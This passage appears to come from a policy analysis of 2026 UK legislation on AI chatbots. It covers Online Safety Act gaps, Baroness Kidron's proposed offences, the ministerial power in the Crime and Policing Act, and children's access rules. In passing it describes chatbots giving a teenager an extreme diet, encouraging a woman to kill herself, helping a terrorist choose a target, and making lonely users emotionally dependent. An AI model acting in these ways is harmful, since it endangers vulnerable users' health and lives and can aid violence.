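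It also has support from Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary who helped to make the law. In November 2026, he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". The committee had asked about Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties to protect them began. Wright thought this might partly reflect new harms appearing as fast as the regime dealt with old ones.

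### Adults

Better codes would still do little for adults. As Woodhouse summarises it, the Act requires services to protect everyone from illegal content, but only under-18s from content that is legal but harmful. If a chatbot gives a 17-year-old an extreme diet that encourages an eating disorder, that content falls in the top tier of the children's duties. Once the user turns 18, the provider has no equivalent duty unless the content amounts to an offence.

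Parliament did this knowingly. Earlier versions of the Bill would have made the largest platforms address legal content that was harmful to adults, but the government removed those duties in November 2022 after objections that companies would suppress lawful speech. Instead, the largest user-to-user services will have to offer adults tools to see less of certain material, including content that encourages suicide or eating disorders. Woods notes that these categories also apply to user-generated content, so they would not cover a company's own chatbot.

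Ministers later asked Ofcom for more protections for adult users. The Network complained that Ofcom did little more than state the minimum the Act required. That criticism is partly fair, but Parliament chose to leave out a general duty about legal content, and Ofcom can't create one.

Rei-Anderson warns that if the duties also covered adults' conversations, companies might have to monitor private chats to comply, and sites such as Hugging Face, which host models for anyone to download, might have to examine each one. Some monitoring already happens. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a person in Canada who later carried out a school shooting, and the company suspended the account but did not tell the police. Canada's AI minister summoned the company to explain why.

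## The attempts to change the law

In February 2026, after the Grok affair, Sir Keir Starmer's government promised to use the Crime and Policing Bill to make chatbots outside the Act protect their users from illegal content. The Bill had passed the Commons the previous summer and was in the Lords. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights, wanted the same Bill to make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot, and the Network backed her. Parliament rejected her proposed offences and gave ministers a power to write new rules later. They do not appear to have used that power yet.

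### The government's power

The government published its clause on 2 March. In the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers admitted that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI and left some services unregulated. Ministers had played down this gap in 2025.

The clause became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Section 216A gives ministers a Henry VIII power, which lets them amend an Act of Parliament by regulations that Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. Ministers may change any provision of the Online Safety Act except its definition of harm. They may do so only to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

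Companies have no duties under the power until ministers make regulations. These could apply to any "AI service", which means an internet service with any part that can generate AI content. Image generators, Replika and a shop's customer service bot would all qualify, wherever the company is based, as long as the service has links to the UK. But ministers may exempt whole kinds of service. Kidron told peers that officials planned to narrow the scope when they drafted the regulations, and that they would not guarantee that generative AI or search would be covered.

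Ofcom would enforce the new rules with its existing powers, including fines. Ministers can copy the duties on illegal content that user-to-user and search services already have. A company would then usually be liable for failing to assess or reduce a risk, not for a single bad reply. Ministers can also make the rules stricter for chatbots than for social media, by taking a duty that now covers only priority offences and extending it to all illegal content.

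The power could close more of the gaps than its critics suggested. Section 216A drops the requirement that illegal content be user-generated, so a company would no longer escape the law on the ground that its own chatbot wrote the reply. It also specifically allows ministers to rewrite section 59(12), the provision on bots, so they could settle whose state of mind counts when a chatbot encourages a woman to kill herself. The words about facilitating priority offences seem to cover a chatbot that helps a terrorist choose a target, although Kidron complained that the clause ignored chatbots that help people plan crimes.

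The main remaining gap would be in protection from lawful harm. Ministers could use this power to bring a companion app under the Act, but not to stop the app from making a teenager dependent on it, because no crime is involved.

### Kidron's offences

Kidron's first attempt was narrower. Her amendment 209 concerned risk assessments for tools that might generate images of child sexual abuse, and the Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). She returned on 18 March with a set of amendments on chatbots in general. The text of one of them, on terrorism and national security, is in the debate published by Parallel Parliament. It would have bound anyone who creates, supplies or otherwise makes available an AI chatbot, and it contained three offences:

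- supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, such as tactics for a terrorist attack or encouragement of activity that threatens public safety;
- supplying a chatbot without having assessed the risk that it will produce such content;
- finding such a risk and failing to take steps against it before releasing the chatbot to the public.

The offences Kidron proposed would have carried a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Police and prosecutors would have enforced them, which was important to Kidron because families had no one to go to for help. The police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue. The new offences would have given them a company to investigate, although a conviction would not in itself have given a family compensation.

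The first offence was the weakest of the three because the draft did not specify how often a chatbot had to produce the content or whether the company had to know about it. It could have covered a model that gave one dangerous answer in a million conversations. English courts usually presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind, so prosecutors might have had to prove more than the wording required, but companies could not have been sure of that in advance. The other two offences were more workable because a company knows whether it has tested its product and what it did about the results.

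The clause would have avoided several of the Act's difficulties. It would have applied regardless of whether the chatbot searched the web, whether users could share its replies, or whether a reply was itself a crime. It would have protected adults as well as children. It would also have required testing before release, which the Network has always wanted.

But it also had gaps. It defined a chatbot as a generative AI system designed to respond like a human or hold human-like conversations. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told MPs that the amendments would miss image generators and AI toys such as Gabbo. She was probably right about image generators that don't converse, but a toy that talks to a child seems to fit the definition.

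### Why the Network backed Kidron

On the day of the vote, Walsh made the Network's case in *Tech companies must be criminally liable for harmful chatbots*, arguing that chatbots are a product safety issue. Makers of toys, kitchen appliances and cars have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and she wanted the same for chatbots, with both companies and executives criminally liable if they failed. She argued that human-like features are a distinct cause of harm, which a law about illegal content would not address, because they create emotional dependence that can lead to isolation, depression, psychosis and sometimes suicide.

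The comparison with toys and cars is useful on when a product should be shown to be safe, but less useful on how. A carmaker can crash-test a car against a known standard, but there is no equally settled test for whether a chatbot will make a lonely person dependent on it, and its replies change with what that person types. Walsh partly answers this by saying that the question comes down to risk assessment and mitigation, but that describes Kidron's second and third offences much better than her first.

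A breach of the Health and Safety at Work Act, the precedent for the Network's duty of care, is a crime, so criminal penalties are a less odd choice than they may seem for people who spent years arguing for a regulator. But specialist inspectors enforce that Act, and Kidron's terrorism clause gave no such role to Ofcom or anyone else.

Kidron's approach had broad support. MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) reports a joint statement of 10 March in which 31 organisations and individuals urged lawmakers to choose it over the government's. By the day of the vote, Walsh wrote, 43 other organisations had joined the Network. They worked on subjects including child abuse, violence against women, suicide, extremism and democratic participation.

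Woods objected to using a crime bill to regulate chatbots. She told Tech Policy Press in April that amending one Act through another was normal, but that a crime bill could only include chatbot rules that concerned illegal activity. The problems with chatbots also involve mental health and addiction, she said, "so you end up with a partial solution". She thought the government may have hurried because of the Lords' push for a social media ban. The alternative was to announce a proper strategy in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme of new laws, but the speech may already have been full.

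The Bill's scope seems to have shaped Kidron's proposal too. The government stayed within that scope by regulating content that was already illegal, and Kidron by making it a crime to supply the product. Neither could use a crime bill to create the general duty of care that Woods had proposed in 2018.

### From the Lords vote to Royal Assent

On 18 March the Lords accepted both remedies. *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that peers had approved Kidron's offences over the government's preferred approach. They also agreed to the government's power by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament. The Bill therefore returned with two different remedies for the same problem to the Commons, where the government had a large majority.

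The government asked MPs to keep only its own proposal. In the Commons debate, Jones argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law. It would cover more kinds of AI product and apply to companies abroad, which matters because most large chatbot companies are foreign. Consultation would also let ministers get expert advice on the details. She said the power meant that chatbots such as Grok "will have to" remove illegal intimate images or face Ofcom. This overstated the power, which requires nothing of Grok until ministers make regulations.

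The Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage replied that the government was still concentrating on taking down content after the harm was done, and that nobody waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. Jones agreed that companies should design out addictive and manipulative features. She said the difficulty was how to do it, and offered a progress report to Parliament by the end of the year.

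Kidron called this "process, not action" when the Bill returned to the Lords on 16 April. In the exchange published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hanson said the two sides shared an aim and disagreed only about which method would be most effective and enforceable. He wanted one coherent approach under the Online Safety Act. Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 115 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament. If four peers had changed sides, the offences would have gone back to the Commons, though MPs could have rejected them again.

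The Bill became law on 29 April. Section 249 requires the progress report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have already put draft regulations before Parliament. It sets no deadline for the regulations.

The government did accept criminal liability for some AI products. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that the same Act creates offences of making or supplying tools designed to generate child abuse images or fake intimate images. Ministers would criminalise supplying a tool built for abuse, but not supplying a general chatbot that somebody could use for it. This distinction is reasonable when the maker tests the chatbot carefully. It is harder to defend when the maker has not tested it at all, which the second offence Kidron proposed would have covered.

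### Objections to the power

Jonathan Hall, a barrister and the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, raised concerns in his *Note on Future Online Safety Regulation* the day after the government published its clause. Because technology moves quickly, he did not argue that such powers are always wrong, but he doubted that Parliament would have the time or the independent information to judge the regulations. He thought Ofcom might not help, because it sees its job as applying rules rather than advising on new ones. He also warned that ministers could use the power to create criminal offences and suggested ruling that out, which the final text does not do.

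MPs must accept or reject such regulations as a whole. If ministers propose sound duties on child abuse images but exempt a type of companion app, an MP who objects to the exemption can oppose it only by voting against the duties as well. The regulations may also be poorly drafted. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a member of the committee that examines them, told peers in a debate published on Parallel Parliament that much of what the committee saw was "lamentable" and often arrived without any assessment of its impact.

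Some academics were less alarmed. Elena Abrusci of Brunel University told Tech Policy Press that parliamentary supervision would be extremely limited, but that the Act already let ministers add offences to its scope in a similar way. Elena Martellozzo of Middlesex University said the powers were not necessarily a blank cheque because they were tied to specific harms. The powers do have that limit, which is why Woods called the solution partial. A wider power would have covered more of the harm that worries the Network, but would have given ministers even more control over the Act.

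Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*, also questioned whether chatbots belong in the Act at all. He pointed out that its rules are designed for social media and search. Chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would complicate a law he already considers too prescriptive. This weakens the government's claim to offer one coherent regime, since enforcement by Ofcom would be the main thing the chatbot rules shared with the rest of the Act. Fava would prefer laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them, which is close to the Network's original idea.

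Graham Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, has a more basic objection. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) doubts that a list of amendments can repair a law with defective foundations. He expects Parliament to keep swinging between flexible duties and detailed rules. He also insists that companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that the Act affects their users' free expression. Smith does not discuss the plans for AI, but his point about predictability applies to both remedies. Nobody yet knows what rules the government would make under its power, and companies would have known the rule in Kidron's first offence but not whether their models complied with it.

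### Powers over children's access

A second law passed on 29 April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, could deal with some lawful harms. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) reports that the Act adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act. This section lets ministers require specified internet services to keep out children below a certain age, or to restrict particular features through measures such as time limits and curfews. Ministers can also change the current age of 13 at which children may consent to the use of their data, and set different ages for different types of service.

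These powers do not depend on illegal content, so ministers could use them to keep a 12-year-old off a companion app or limit the hours of use. The government's consultation, from March to 26 May, asked about minimum ages, feature restrictions and time limits for chatbots. The timetable is also firmer than the Crime and Policing Act's. Osborne Clarke note that ministers "must" use the powers as they consider appropriate after the consultation. Ministers had to report on progress by 29 July, with regulations to follow within 12 months.

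Woods's objection to relying on age checks also applies here, since a child who turns 16 may meet the same manipulative companion that was off limits the day before. Much also depends on which services ministers choose. By November the government was preparing to ban under-16s from social media. Smith quotes a minister who said the ban would cover user-to-user platforms that let people post material and have an algorithm. That description would exclude a standalone chatbot, so ministers would need a separate rule to cover one.

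### The second half of 2026

After the change of prime minister, the Network coordinated another joint statement, signed by 47 of its partners. The signatories listed in the copy published by Check My Ads, which campaigns on online advertising, include the NSPCC, Samaritans, the Internet Watch Foundation, Full Fact and Kidron's own 5Rights. Woods signed as an individual. The signatories complained that the government was bringing chatbots only "partially" into the Act, on the basis of content, and said it should regulate them as harmful products.

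The Network also proposed an annual Bill on digital media, data and communications, which a permanent committee of both Houses would examine. This is its best answer to ministers' argument that they need the Henry VIII power because Acts of Parliament take too long. An annual Bill would give ministers a regular chance to change the law while letting MPs and peers amend the text. It would still take up parliamentary time every year, which governments are usually reluctant to promise.

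The next large announcement came on 8 September, when the culture secretary Lisa Nandy promised a new Act to make major technology platforms build protections for children into devices. In the statement, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), she also said that apps used by children would have to stop them seeing or sharing nudity. That could affect a chatbot that produces images, but Nandy did not mention chatbots. Her Bill could still give campaigners another opportunity, because it would be about online safety rather than crime.

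Woods gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November. She said it was legitimate to hold companies responsible for the design of their services because they control it and because it influences how people behave. She added that requiring companies to examine what they are developing would help the law last. She cautioned that the Act covers only one part of the market and "could never have been a silver bullet".

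Another witness, the former minister Damian Collins, said Ofcom had told the committee that the Act does not oblige platforms to look for illegal content proactively. He disagrees, because he reads the Act's duty to prevent access to such content as requiring them to look for it. If ministers copy the existing duties into regulations for AI services, the same disagreement will arise over chatbots unless the regulations settle it.

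Later that month MPs identified some of the same gaps in the law on advanced AI generally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps, including safety evidence before release, independent checks on companies' safety claims, a power to stop, and liability and redress. The report covered much more than companion apps, but in March Walsh had also asked for evidence of safety before release.

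As of 5 December, the government did not appear to have published the progress report on chatbots or any draft regulations. It has until the end of the month to publish one of them.
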